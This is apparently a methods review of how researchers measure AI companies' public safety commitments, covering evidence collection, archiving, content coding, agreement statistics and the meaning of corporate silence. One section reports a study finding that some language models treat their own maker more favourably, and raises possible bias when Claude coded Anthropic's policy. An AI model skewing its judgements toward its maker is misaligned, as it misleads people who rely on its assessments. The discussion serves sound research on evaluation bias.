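Discrimination was the most commonly acknowledged risk, cited by 41% of the top 100 companies, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 35%. None of the 100 acknowledged that power could concentrate among those who control AI, or that competition could lead developers to neglect safety, though experts in a companion survey had placed both among the most severe risks. Across all the risks compared, severity and acknowledgement were essentially uncorrelated (Spearman's rho of −0.16, on a scale from −1 to 1, with an interval that includes zero).

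Companies were more likely to acknowledge a risk when experts rated their sector as more vulnerable to it. Each extra point on the five-point vulnerability scale was associated with a 7.4 percentage point increase in the chance that a company acknowledged the risk. Even so, companies did not mention the risk in 77% of the cases where experts judged their sector "extremely vulnerable" to it.

The sample includes the luxury firm Hermès, the distiller Kweichow Moutai and McDonald's, along with many miners and manufacturers. Companies like these have less reason to write about a race between AI developers than the developers do. Readers can therefore learn something about big business from the 62% figure, but little about the companies that build frontier models.

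The result for developers of general-purpose AI needs more caution. Of the 13 in the top 100, 11 acknowledged discrimination but only two acknowledged misalignment, meaning AI systems that act against human goals. Anthropic and OpenAI are not among the 13, although the Future of Life Institute credits Anthropic with solid tests for misalignment. Anthropic has since issued a share prospectus, so a repeat of the study might include it and find a higher figure for misalignment even if no company had changed its views.

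The researchers also found that 71 of the top 100 companies reported some measure to reduce AI risks, while 68 acknowledged a risk. At least three companies therefore reported a measure without acknowledging any risk.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits, including the absence of leading developers, documents they may have missed, and the gap between public statements and internal practice. They also disclose that Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the work and reviewed its design, and that some of the group's funders are in the sample. They say no funder influenced data collection or analysis.

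### Languages and cut-off dates

Searching in English can miss commitments that companies publish in other languages. Saeri and colleagues searched in English, although 111 of their 200 companies have headquarters outside the United States, including 26 in China and 11 in Japan. Only seven documents in the corpus were in Chinese, and a fluent reader searched those by hand. Many large companies translate their annual reports, but they may not translate internal policies or ethics statements. A low figure for Chinese or Japanese companies could therefore reflect only what they publish in English.

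Reviewers may misread evidence from an unfamiliar legal system, so the Future of Life Institute gives them a short account of Chinese laws and technical standards in each domain. This is meant to keep them from assuming that every company governs itself through published policies in the American style. It should make the grading fairer, but it can't make up for Chinese documents that the researchers never found.

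Every study also needs a cut-off date, after which new evidence no longer counts. Without one, the companies that researchers checked last would have had longer to improve. The White House study used a cut-off of 31 December 2024. Stelling and colleagues scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, and Anthropic released version 3.0 after their assessment closed. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026 and sent it to its reviewers the same day, which kept the delay before publication to about a month. Saeri and colleagues published in October 2026, but they found most of their documents in a search in January and February.

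Using the same cut-off date for every company can still be unfair. By the end of 2024, the first seven White House signatories had been given 17 months to act on their commitments, and Apple only five. Apple scored lowest, at 13%, and *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* found that earlier signatories generally scored higher. Time probably explains only part of this, since the early signatories were also leading AI developers. Scoring each company again at an equal interval after it signed would help to separate the two effects. In the study by Saeri and colleagues, companies that replied to the June emails could propose newer documents, so their cut-off was about four months later than that of the other companies.

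### Which documents count

SaferAI's first assessment, in 2024, covered all the documents companies had made public, including model cards and research papers. Its later study, by Stelling and colleagues, covered only the frameworks, mainly because a framework commits a company to a continuing practice, while a model card or paper may describe something the company did once. Anthropic, for example, wrote about open-ended red-teaming in 2022. If its current framework does not mention the practice, an outsider cannot tell whether Anthropic still does it.

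Stelling and colleagues were also worried that a broad search could unfairly favour larger companies, because some companies publish far more than others. Model cards differ in depth even within one company, which makes them hard to score consistently. Saeri and colleagues also left out model cards, because their search was not designed to find them and the few it found had turned up by chance.

The narrower scope changes the rankings. Stelling and colleagues scored Meta slightly higher than Google DeepMind (21% to 20%) because Meta's framework was more explicit about modelling risks and monitoring released models. AI Lab Watch, which also considered research and other conduct, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Both results can be right, because a company with a good written policy may do less safety work than a rival with a vague one.

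*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* covers model cards, blog posts, research papers and pages about rewards for finding bugs, as well as policies, because one of the eight commitments is to report publicly on new models. The researchers also asked Perplexity, an AI search engine, what each company had done that might fit each indicator, and checked the pages it returned. They accepted only information that a company had disclosed deliberately and directly, which ruled out leaks, press reports and outside analysis.

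The researchers defend scoring companies only on what they publish as fairer, because each company then controls its own score and can correct a low one by releasing the missing information. But this means researchers cannot count evidence against a company unless the company supplies it. They also acknowledge that a company could keep its word and still score zero, because apart from the commitment on public reporting, the signatories never promised to publish proof of what they did.

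The Future of Life Institute also prefers company documents, but it accepts reports from credible news outlets because investigative journalists have uncovered practices that companies did not disclose. It has little alternative for some of the indicators in its index, which grades how companies respond to serious incidents, how they govern military uses of their models, and whether employees can safely raise concerns. A company's description of its whistleblowing policy, for instance, would be a poor guide to how it treats whistleblowers. The index criticises Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

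Reporters write more about famous companies, so researchers are more likely to hear about failures at OpenAI than at Naver, a South Korean internet company. Press reports can also be wrong, and a company may be unable to rebut one without revealing confidential information. Leaks are even harder to use, because researchers often cannot check whether a leaked policy is genuine or was ever in force.

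These objections justify careful use of press reports more than a complete ban. Researchers should rely on a company's own documents to establish what it has promised, since a leaked memo is not a commitment to the public. But if they also exclude outside evidence when studying what the company does, the company gets to choose most of the evidence they see. Researchers who want to study both can label each piece of evidence by its source and publish one score based on company documents alone and another based on all the evidence. Readers could then see which findings depend on press reports.

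### Keeping the evidence

Companies change and remove documents on their websites. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* reports that companies often retire documents or bury them several layers deep. Zhu found nine cases in which a company changed the text of a framework file but kept the same web address or version label, so two researchers could cite the same policy by the same name after reading different texts.

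Researchers save copies of the documents because companies may stop offering old versions. Saeri and colleagues stored every document, including web pages, as a PDF. Zhu kept each file as the company had published it, along with a plain-text version for searching and a record of where it came from. When companies no longer offered an old version, Zhu searched the Internet Archive, a non-profit library that saves dated copies of web pages, and recovered fourteen files. Zhu could not find three other versions known to have existed.

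Zhu also gave each file a hash, a short string of characters calculated from the file's contents. Changing even one comma produces a different string, so two researchers can compare hashes to check that their files are identical. A hash cannot show who wrote the document or when it went online. An Internet Archive copy is better evidence of both, because the archive is independent of the company and the researcher.

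A version label is useful but not sufficient, so a good record also includes the exact date and the hash. The month is not precise enough. METR's index lists versions 3.1 and 3.2 of Anthropic's policy under April 2026, so "Anthropic's policy as of April 2026" could mean either. Researchers should also avoid inferring missing versions from gaps in the numbering. Anthropic went from 2.2 to 3.0, but that does not show that a 2.3 existed. Zhu accepted a version only on evidence from the company's own pages or the Internet Archive, and used other people's trackers only for leads.

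A company's own list of changes cannot replace the old texts. The list in a second Anthropic document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. Anthropic has withdrawn the first three, so readers cannot check the list against them.

When researchers quote the exact passage behind each code, readers can check the judgement without searching through a long policy. Zhu used scripts to compare 2,130 quoted fields with the stored texts. This guards against misquotation, but an accurate quotation can still be given the wrong code. Zhu also matched all nine passages that Stelling and colleagues had quoted with page numbers, which is good evidence that both studies used the same texts.

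Researchers also need to record how they chose the companies. The Future of Life Institute links to an archived copy of the leaderboard it used, so readers can check which companies were near the top on 11 April 2026. Saeri and colleagues have posted their data and code online, and Zhu has deposited the corpus, the coding sheets and a list of every file in a public archive with a permanent identifier. Companies own the copyright in their policies, which can limit sharing. If researchers cannot republish a document, they can at least publish its address, version, date and hash, so that anyone who finds another copy can check that it is the same.

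## Coding the text and checking that coders agree

After saving the documents, researchers start the content analysis, sorting text into categories under written rules. Every total in an index comes from many small judgements, such as whether a sentence about "external experts" counts as a promise of outside testing. Readers have little reason to trust the totals unless a second coder using the same rules would make mostly the same judgements.

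### From sentence to code

Researchers first divide the material into units, each of which receives a code. Zhu's unit is one commitment in one framework. Studies that compare companies usually treat each pairing of a company and a question as a unit, so ten companies and a hundred questions make a thousand units.

A unit can be hard to interpret without the rest of the document. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Legalese*, used a language model to code 10,000 website privacy policies. They point out that companies that keep data indefinitely often do so only with anonymised or aggregated data. They therefore gave the model the full list of data a company collects before asking it to code what the company does with that data. Coders of safety frameworks also need this kind of context, because a definition early in a framework can limit a promise made much later.

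Coders use a codebook to decide which sentences to include and how to sort them. Zhu counts a sentence if the company (or a named role within it) is the grammatical subject and the verb commits it to something. The accepted verbs range from "will" to "consider". Definitions, descriptions of risks, other people's duties and reports of past tests don't count. The coder assigns each commitment to one of nine subjects, such as security or third-party involvement, then compares it with the next version of the framework and marks it as retained, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated. New commitments get a separate code.

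Codebooks also need rules for awkward cases, and these rules can affect the results. If a revision makes a commitment stricter in one way and looser in another, Zhu codes it as weakened and flags it. This helps coders agree, but it also raises the share of changes coded as weakened, which falls from 75% to 70% when the 54 flagged changes are left out.

Before the main coding, researchers try the codebook on a small sample and rewrite any rules that lead coders to disagree. The sample should ideally come from outside the study, so that nobody adjusts the rules to suit the results. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which contains a codebook for scoring research papers, has coders practise on a paper that the audit doesn't cover. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) found that clarifying a vague codebook made human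 coders agree more with one another and with language models.

At least two coders then work through the material without seeing each other's codes, noting a source and a quotation for each decision. The researchers measure agreement before anyone discusses the disputed units, because discussion would raise measured agreement without making the rules clearer. They then settle the disputes and publish each final code with its quotation. Publishing each coder's initial codes also helps readers, who can't calculate agreement from the final codes alone. Zhu released the codes from every stage.

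### Yes-or-no indicators and graded scales

Researchers have to choose between yes-or-no indicators and scales with several levels. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023) used 100 yes-or-no indicators in the first edition of *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. They argue that narrow questions leave less room for personal judgement and make it easier to keep indicators from overlapping.

Yes-or-no indicators can give very different companies the same code. Jennifer Wang and three colleagues used them in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They gave Meta the point for protecting children because it works with two child protection organisations, even though, in their view, end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. A company with a much larger programme and no such drawback would have received the same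 point. Similarly, a company that narrowly misses the standard scores no better than one that has done nothing.

A graded scale preserves these differences but gives coders more boundaries to disagree about. Suppose a company gets 0 for no outside audit, 1 for a limited audit and 2 for a thorough one. Two coders may agree on the facts but disagree about whether a three-week review by a small firm is "limited" or "thorough". Researchers may also be tempted to average graded codes, which assumes that the step from 0 to 1 is worth as much as the step from 1 to 2. Under the codebook in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, which uses a 0, 1, 2 scale, coders must choose the lower score unless the evidence for the higher one is explicit. This rule should reduce disagreement, but it also biases scores downward in doubtful cases.

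A good compromise is to divide a broad question into several narrow ones. Instead of grading audits from 0 to 2, coders can record whether an audit took place, whether an outside firm did it and whether the company published the results. Wang and colleagues similarly defend their method by noting that others can combine many small yes-or-no codes into a more complex scale. Dividing the question works less well for qualities such as thoroughness, which may not break down into separate facts.

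### The White House study

Wang and colleagues assessed how far the sixteen companies that signed the 2023 White House commitments had kept them. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, with two to seven per commitment, each a direct excerpt from the White House text. This gave 480 pairs of company and indicator. A "yes" meant that the researchers had found a public company document with good enough evidence for that indicator.

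The White House had not defined what would count as meeting the commitments, so the researchers wrote their own criteria and refined them as they scored and found disagreements. For example, to get the point for empowering trust and safety teams, a company had to identify such a team and show that it had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection met this standard. Developing criteria this way keeps them realistic, but it merges the pilot with the main study, so some of the recorded disagreement may come from coders still working out the rules.

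Two of the four authors independently scored every pair, and they agreed on 363 of the 480 (75.6%). All four then discussed the other 117 pairs until they agreed on a score for each. They attribute the disagreements mainly to the vague wording of the commitments and to uneven detail in the companies' documents.

OpenAI scored highest, meeting 25 of 30 indicators (83%), and Apple lowest, meeting four (13%). According to the published paper, Anthropic scored 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, and Amazon and Meta 67% each. These five companies and OpenAI were then the six members of the Frontier Model Forum. The ten other signatories averaged 41%. All sixteen companies got the point for reporting what their models can do, which the paper attributes to market forces. None got the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

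There are about seven disputed pairs per company, each worth 3.3 percentage points. Coding disagreements are very unlikely to explain the 70-point gap between OpenAI and Apple. But OpenAI finished only one indicator ahead of Anthropic, so a different decision on a single disputed pair could have produced a tie.

The average score depends on which version of the study a reader opens:

| Version | Average in the abstract | Average in the main text |
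|---|---|---|
| Full-length preprint | 52% | 52.3% |
| Journal's web page | 52% | None (abstract only) |
| Published paper | 54% | 53.3% |

The best figure to cite is 53.3%, because the preprint's table gives a score for every pair and these add up to 256 out of 480 points. Small inconsistencies remain elsewhere. Palantir's score is 37% in the text of both papers but 47% in the table, because three indicators on model weights are counted as met in the table but not in the text. These inconsistencies don't change the general picture, but researchers who reuse the data should start from the table and note which version they used.

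### Correcting agreement for chance

An agreement rate of 75.6% sounds high, but two people who answered at random would also agree fairly often. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for two coders, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when the coders always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. Researchers calculate chance agreement from how often each coder used each code.

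Wang and colleagues report that their coders agreed on 75.6% of pairs, but not how often each coder said yes, so kappa can only be estimated. Suppose both coders said yes at the final rate of about 53%. By chance, they would both say yes to 0.53 × 0.53, or 28%, of pairs and both say no to 0.47 × 0.47, or 22%. Chance agreement is therefore about 0.50, and kappa is (0.756 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or about 0.51, which means the coders achieved about half of the agreement possible beyond chance.

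Wang and colleagues published no kappa, and the calculated value of 0.51 depends on the assumption about how often the coders said yes. The exact rate makes little difference, though. If both coders had said yes to only 40% of pairs, kappa would be 0.49.

The same shortcut can be tested on the 2023 transparency index, for which Bommasani and colleagues published both percent agreement and kappa. Their coders agreed on 85.2% of 1,000 pairs, and the average final score was 37 out of 100. Assuming that both coders said yes 37% of the time, chance agreement is about 0.53 and kappa about 0.68, close to the published 0.67. The shortcut may also work for the White House study, which had a similar design and shared two authors with the index, but this test doesn't prove it.

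The raw agreement rates understate the gap between the projects. Agreement of 75.6% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.51, and 85.2% to about 0.67. Wang and colleagues describe their 75.6% as "substantial agreement", but a kappa of 0.51 would be "moderate" on the scale by the statisticians Landis and Koch that Bommasani and colleagues cite. "Substantial" begins just above 0.60 on that scale.

Kappa in its basic form is limited to two coders and treats all disagreements as equally serious. Krippendorff's alpha can handle more coders, missing codes and graded scales. Its formula uses disagreement instead of agreement:

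alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

On a graded scale, researchers can give large disagreements more weight than small ones. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* uses weighted kappa with quadratic weights, which count a disagreement between 0 and 2 four times as much as one between 0 and 1.

Many researchers use the cut-offs Krippendorff suggested for alpha. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) applies them to 46 language models, classing an alpha of at least 0.80 as reliable, 0.67 to 0.79 as tentative and anything lower as unreliable. Under the assumption used above, alpha for the White House study would also be about 0.51, well below the tentative range. These cut-offs are conventions, and a lower alpha may be acceptable for rough comparisons between groups of companies, but it is a poor basis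 for ranking companies that are one or two points apart.

Both statistics can also be low when the coding is good. Kappa falls when one category dominates, according to *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026), so a low kappa alongside a high agreement rate doesn't necessarily mean the coders did poorly. In one of Zhu's checks, the codes for whether a change was material matched on 93% of rows, but alpha was only 0.43. About 93% of the changes in that sample were material, so coders who assigned codes at random in those proportions would have agreed about 87% of the time. When chance agreement is that high, almost any disagreement lowers alpha a lot. Researchers should publish the raw agreement rate, the corrected statistic and the share of units in each category, because any one of these can mislead on its own.

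### What discussion and review add

Most projects settle disagreements by discussion, as Wang and colleagues did. This method, called consensus scoring, probably improves the final codes. In the 2023 transparency index, researchers often disagreed because one of them had overlooked a relevant document, which is easy to correct by talking.

Discussion is less helpful when the coders have read the same words differently. They will still agree on a final code, perhaps because one argued better or was more senior, but another team might settle the same dispute the other way. A project that reports only its consensus scores therefore gives readers no evidence of reliability. To measure that reliability, researchers would need two teams to code and discuss the same material separately. This is expensive, and none of the studies described here did it. The estimated kappa of 0.51 for the White House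 study measures agreement between the two coders' first decisions. The final scores may be more reliable, but nobody has measured their reliability.

It takes less work to have colleagues review the finished codes and their justifications and object to any that look wrong. This can catch misquotations, missed documents and obvious slips, but reviewers have already seen the codes and may accept one they wouldn't have chosen themselves. Tang and colleagues avoided this problem by validating their model's output blind, whereas an earlier project on privacy policies used a check that was not blind.

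A spot check can make coding look much more accurate than it is, as it did in Zhu's study. After a first round of coding, Zhu accepted 466 of the 710 rows without individual review, then spot-checked 45 of them and changed one, which suggests an error rate of about 2%. Later, three fresh coding runs, made without access to the earlier codes, differed from them on 249 of the 710 rows. The resulting corrections changed 125 of the codes recording whether a company had announced a change. The comparison is rough, because the 249 include rows outside the accepted group and a row counted even if only one run differed.

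Companies can review their scores too. Bommasani and colleagues sent every company its scores and justifications before publication. Eight of the ten companies contested about 70 scores in all, and the resulting changes added about 10 points to those companies' combined total. This review is a useful safeguard against missed evidence but not against undeserved points, which companies have little reason to contest.

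### Language models as coders

Language models can code in hours what would take people weeks, and they can repeat the work as often as needed. There is now fairly strong evidence that they can follow a codebook. Nakamura and colleagues took yes-or-no coding tasks from 14 published political science studies and drew 100 texts from each. Thirteen language models and three doctoral students, who were also the paper's authors, coded the same texts under the same instructions, and the students did not discuss difficult cases. The recent models, apart from one that was older and weaker, agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with one another.

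The models also tended to disagree on the same texts that divided the humans. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement comes from ambiguous texts and rules, and that researchers shouldn't automatically treat the human as right and the model as wrong. They suggest running several models and having a person review the texts on which the models disagree. This seems like a sensible use of limited time for safety frameworks, since careful reading matters more for a clause such as "we may, as appropriate, seek external input" than for "we will publish a report every year".

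These were not company policies, however, and models that succeed at one task may fail at another. Nakamura and colleagues cite other work in which models performed poorly with codebooks for complex concepts that researchers had defined themselves. "Material change to a commitment" is arguably such a concept, so a project should test its models on a sample of its own material.

*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026), a study of a conversational AI system, offers a good rule for deciding when a model can code text. The study needed codes for 17,930 turns of conversation. Before looking at any results, the researchers decided to accept a model for a given code only if its agreement with the human answers came within 0.05 of the agreement between two human coders. Setting the rule in advance prevents researchers from picking whichever model gives the most convenient results. But the rule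 sets a low standard when the human coders often disagree. If two people reach a kappa of only 0.51, a model could pass with 0.46.

#### The checks in *Silent Revision*

Zhu used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to help with the first round of coding and then corrected the results. The coder also judged how well the company's own account of the revision disclosed each material change. A change was "announced" if a reader of that account would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. It was "partially announced" if the account mentioned the commitment or its general type but not the direction or substance of the change, and "silent" if the account did not identify the change at all.

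Zhu then ran several reliability checks, all with Claude models. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for each. The last column covers only the rows where the coder had to choose between these three codes.

| Comparison | Was the change material? | Outcome (weakened, removed and so on) | Was it announced? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three new runs of the same model, compared with one another (710 rows) | 0.92–0.94 | 0.90–0.91 | 0.76–0.80 |
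| Blind coding of the disputed rows, compared with Zhu's codes (249 rows) | 0.43 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| Two other Claude models, each compared with Zhu's codes (50 rows) | 0.94 and 1.00 | 0.92 and 0.92 | 0.59 and 0.60 |
| The same two models, compared with each other (50 rows) | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.79 |

Coders agreed closely on whether a change was material, except for one score of 0.43, which reflects the lopsided sample described earlier. The codes for whether a company announced a change are much less reliable. Their agreement scores, 0.59 and 0.60, fall below Krippendorff's minimum for tentative conclusions, and they come from only 33 rows, so the true values could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.8.

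The two extra models agreed with each other more than with Zhu about what had been announced, possibly because Claude models share an interpretation of "partially announced" that differs from Zhu's. How coders interpret that category affects the findings. As Zhu revised the codes, the share of changes coded as fully silent fell from 53% to 30%. The share coded as either silent or partially announced fell only from 67% to 64%, so readers can rely on that figure more.

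Zhu also tested whether a simpler yes-or-no code would have solved the problem. Merging "announced" with "partially announced" raised raw agreement from 76% to 94%, but raised alpha only to 0.64 and 0.72 for the two models. Merging "partially announced" with "silent" instead gave alphas of 0.64 and 0.58. So a yes-or-no code isn't automatically more reliable than a graded one, and its reliability depends heavily on whether the researcher counts a partial announcement as a yes or a no.

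No human coded the material independently of Zhu, who calls this the study's most consequential limitation. Zhu wrote the codebook, had a hypothesis about the results and settled the disputes. The checks are good evidence that Claude models can apply the codebook consistently, at least when judging materiality. Having even one independent person code the same 50 rows would have shown whether someone else reads the rules the same way.

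#### Why agreement between models is not validity

Several models can agree because they are all right or because they all make the same mistake. They may share mistakes because they learned from much of the same text and follow the same instructions. If a codebook wrongly counts every mention of an audit as a promise of one, models can apply the rule perfectly, agree with each other, and all miscode the mentions that aren't promises.

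*What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) reports a coding problem that a check against human codes revealed but agreement between models did not. Two models from different companies coded 451 events and market contracts on three dimensions. On one dimension their alpha was 0.76, above the study's minimum of 0.67. But the first blind check of that dimension against human codes, on 48 units, gave an alpha of only 0.417. A later check on 24 new units gave 0.772, which is encouraging, though the sample is small.

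The coding procedure can also produce false agreement. *TACT* (2026) describes a method in which three models from different families code each text. To save effort, another model first screens the list of codes, and the three coders see only those it selects as likely to apply. If the screening model drops the correct code, none of the three can choose it, and they may all agree on the next best option. *TACT* warns that alpha can miss such shared errors and that researchers have to check validity themselves. In one project that used the method, two researchers coded 67 sets of responses by hand, and the models' kappa with them was 0.95, close to the 0.94 between the two researchers.

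Human coders can also share mistakes, especially if they trained together or wrote the codebook, so their codes aren't a perfect standard for judging a model's. Comparing the two is still useful because people and models are less likely to make the same errors. A stronger test of validity for company commitments would be to ask experienced contract lawyers who haven't seen the codebook which sentences they think bind the company.

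#### When a model codes its maker's policy

The safety frameworks that Claude coded for Zhu included one from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. This is a conflict of interest, even if nobody at Anthropic intended it. Two revisions of Anthropic's framework supply 165 of the 392 material changes used to measure how much companies announce.

Some evidence suggests that models favour their makers. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. They found strong evidence that models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI treated their own company more favourably than the others, but no such evidence for models from Alibaba, Meta and Google. The effect was largest for xAI, at 0.15 on a scale where 1 would mean complete favouritism.

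A model has far less freedom when it applies a codebook to a policy, choosing between codes such as "weakened" and "retained", than when it answers open-ended questions about a scandal in the news. Zhu's final codes also record 56 of the 60 changes to existing commitments in version 3.0 as weakening, removing or relocating them, which makes gross favouritism towards Anthropic unlikely. A subtler bias is possible, for instance in borderline decisions about whether Anthropic had announced a change.

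Hiding the company's name would help only a little, because terms such as "Responsible Scaling Policy" identify Anthropic to language models and to people who know the field. A better approach is to have models from several companies code every framework and then compare their results. If Claude is more lenient than OpenAI's model on Anthropic's framework, but no more lenient on Google's or Meta's, favouritism is a likely explanation. If Claude is more lenient on all of them, it probably interprets the codebook more generously. For a small project that can't do this, the simplest precaution is to give each company's documents to a human coder or to another company's model.

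## What it means when a company publishes nothing

When two coders find nothing in a company's documents, they usually agree on a zero, but their agreement does not explain why the evidence is missing. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* gives a zero when the researchers found no relevant document or found one that fell short of their criteria. Stelling and colleagues give 0% when a safety framework does not mention a practice. Readers can easily mistake a zero in either study for proof that a company fails to do something.

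### Four states behind one number

Suppose a company scores zero for an insider threat programme, which watches for employees who might steal or leak model weights. At least four situations could produce that zero:

- The company has no such programme.
- It has one and keeps it private.
- It has described the programme on a page that the researchers missed.
- It has no occasion to run one, perhaps because it develops no models.

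When a company publishes nothing about a programme to protect its model weights, the weights are less safe only if the company needs such a programme and doesn't have one. The company may have a programme that it keeps private, which is at worst a lack of openness. The researchers may have mistakenly overlooked a published page, or the company may have no models and therefore no weights to steal.

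The White House study does not always give a company zero when a commitment doesn't apply to it. It gives full marks for watermarking to companies whose main models produce no images or sound, and eight of the sixteen companies got all four watermarking points this way. The average watermarking score was 92% across all sixteen, but about 84% among the eight companies that had something to mark. Palantir gained the most from such default points, which make up seven of its 14 points in the study's full table. Leaving out those seven indicators would lower its score from 47% to 30%.

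The study's scoring of bug bounties, which are rewards for outsiders who report flaws, makes companies look less compliant than they were. The White House text let companies either set up new rewards or add AI systems to an existing programme, but the researchers scored each option as a separate indicator. Google added AI to its existing programme and got a zero for not creating a new one. Inflection, which had no existing programme, created one but got a zero for not extending one. The average score for this commitment was 34%, although half of the companies had met it by doing at least one of the two.

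### Should silence count as failure?

The case for penalising silence has two premises. A company that makes a public pledge owes the public evidence that it has kept the pledge, and companies can easily publish such evidence. Publishing nothing should therefore count against a company.

"Counted against it" could mean that the company has been too secretive, or that it probably does not do what it promised. The two premises support the first claim much better than the second.

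The White House commitments were meant partly to earn public trust, and people have little reason to trust a promise they cannot check. This provides some basis for a duty to show evidence. The researchers add that companies had spoken in favour of transparency. But companies promised to publish only under the commitment on public reporting, which accounts for just 40 of the study's 224 zeros. The other 184 need not mean that a company broke its word. The researchers recommend that future pledges require a progress report, for example after six months, which is a good idea partly because this pledge did not require one.

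The premise is stronger for the Seoul commitments, because the six signatories without a framework had promised to publish one. It matters less when researchers score a document without making claims about the company's conduct. Stelling and colleagues assess what a framework says, and anyone who has read the whole framework knows whether it mentions internal audits. They defend low scores for omissions by arguing that companies should document these practices publicly. They concede that a company with strong but undocumented practices might score below one with weaker practices and clearer documents.

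Half of the White House signatories had published some account of how they were meeting the commitments, so publishing is evidently possible. Anthropic has a page that lists each of its commitments next to what it has done. The White House study argues that companies could probably disclose more without harming their finances, reputation or security. This is plausible for general facts. A spy would learn almost nothing from a statement that a company has an insider threat programme, but could make good use of a list of the file transfers that set off its alarms.

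A company may not be free to publish facts that it has shared in confidence with a government or a competitor. The study's indicator on sharing information with governments requires the information to be non-public but the evidence of sharing to be public. Only OpenAI and Anthropic scored the point on this indicator, for agreements that give the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. Other companies could also announce that they share information with a government without revealing the information itself, provided the government agrees.

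Researchers who conclude that a silent company probably does nothing must assume that companies with a good practice usually publish it. Suppose 80 out of 100 companies have an insider threat programme, and no company falsely claims to have one. If 72 of the 80 disclose it, 28 companies are silent, and eight of those (29%) have a programme. If only 40 disclose it, 60 are silent, and 40 of those (67%) have one. Silence is evidence of inaction in both cases, because it lowers the probability of a programme from 80%, but in the second case most silent companies still have one. Researchers rarely know what share of the companies with a practice publish it.

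### The security of model weights

Model weights are a hard test for this argument, because protecting them is important and disclosing the protections in full would weaken them. The White House study has three indicators for weight security: security measures specific to the weights, an insider threat programme, and limits on which employees have access. The 17% average mentioned earlier comes from the study's abstract. The results section gives the same eleven zeros but an average of 22.9%.

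The difference comes from Palantir. Amazon and Google have one point each, and Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI have two each, for a total of eight out of a possible 48. The full table adds three default points for Palantir because, to the researchers' knowledge, it does not develop frontier models.

| Treatment of Palantir | Points | Average | Companies with zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three zeros | 8 of 48 | 16.7% | 11 of 16 |
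| Three points by default | 11 of 48 | 22.9% | 10 of 16 |
| Left out as not applicable | 8 of 45 | 17.8% | 10 of 15 |

The results section therefore combines an average from one treatment with a count of zeros from another. The 17% figure is the better one to cite because it matches the eleven zeros and hardly changes if Palantir is left out. It is hard to defend giving a company full marks for protecting model weights it does not have.

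The researchers gave zeros for very different reasons. They found nothing relevant from Adobe, Scale AI or Stability AI. IBM sells related security services to clients but does not clearly state that it uses them for its own Granite models. Cohere limits access to its cloud infrastructure to employees who need it, but the researchers did not count this as restricting access to weights. Meta had said it intended to detect insider threats but gave no evidence that it had started. Meta and Stability AI let anyone download the weights of the models the study scored, so those weights needed protection only before release.

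None of these reasons is evidence that a company leaves its weights unguarded, and IBM probably uses some of the security it sells. The data support only the claim that most signatories have not published adequate evidence of protecting their weights. The abstract describes this as "systemically poor performance" on weight security, which sounds like a finding about the security itself. It is still fair to criticize the companies for publishing too little, because at least one company met each of the three indicators with public evidence, so the others could probably say more than they do.

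The Future of Life Institute's index has no separate item on protecting model weights. The institute says companies rarely disclose what they spend on this, so it looks instead at how they assess the cybersecurity risks of their models. Plans for protecting weights can still affect the grades through companies' safety frameworks. Google DeepMind, for instance, got credit for basing its security levels on those of RAND, a research organisation.

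This approach avoids accusing a company of something nobody has checked, but companies lose nothing by staying silent. It also produces an overall safety grade that largely leaves out whether somebody could steal the model, which many readers would expect it to cover. It would be better to keep the item, label it as a measure of disclosure and publish it separately from the total.

### Silence under a different law

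Chinese companies publish fewer voluntary safety commitments than American ones, and the law may be part of the reason. According to the Future of Life Institute, China's rules require AI services to register their algorithms, assess security before deployment and label AI-generated content. Fines can reach 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover. A company may therefore have assessed a model for the regulator and published nothing about it. It also has little reason to pledge to do what the law already requires.

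This explanation works well for labels on AI-generated content, but less well for the severe risks that most safety frameworks address. The institute found no binding national rule or standard in China that explicitly covers frontier risks. A draft standard from Shanghai lists deception, self-replication and help with biological weapons among the capabilities a model might have, but the draft is not binding. Shenzhen requires high-risk applications to be assessed in advance but does not specify which risks, and its rule does not apply to the models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai. If one of these companies publishes no test for biological risks, there is little reason under Chinese law to think that a regulator has one on file.

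The institute also says it is unclear whether companies are more likely to keep their own voluntary promises, which are common in the United States, or to follow draft laws and standards, which are common in China. It lets reviewers draw their own conclusions, which is reasonable given the uncertainty. But two reviewers can then treat the same gap differently, and readers cannot tell when this happens because individual grades are confidential.

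For tests of biological and chemical risks, the index's evidence sheets list "Not Mentioned" for DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral, and note that Z.ai gives no details of its evaluations. All four companies received an F for risk assessment. Unlike the sheets, the grades don't distinguish companies that published nothing from companies that did badly. On governance, some reviewers found "not much to evaluate" at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there. A lack of published policies is weak evidence of bad conduct, and a lack of reported scandals is weak evidence of good conduct for the same reason.

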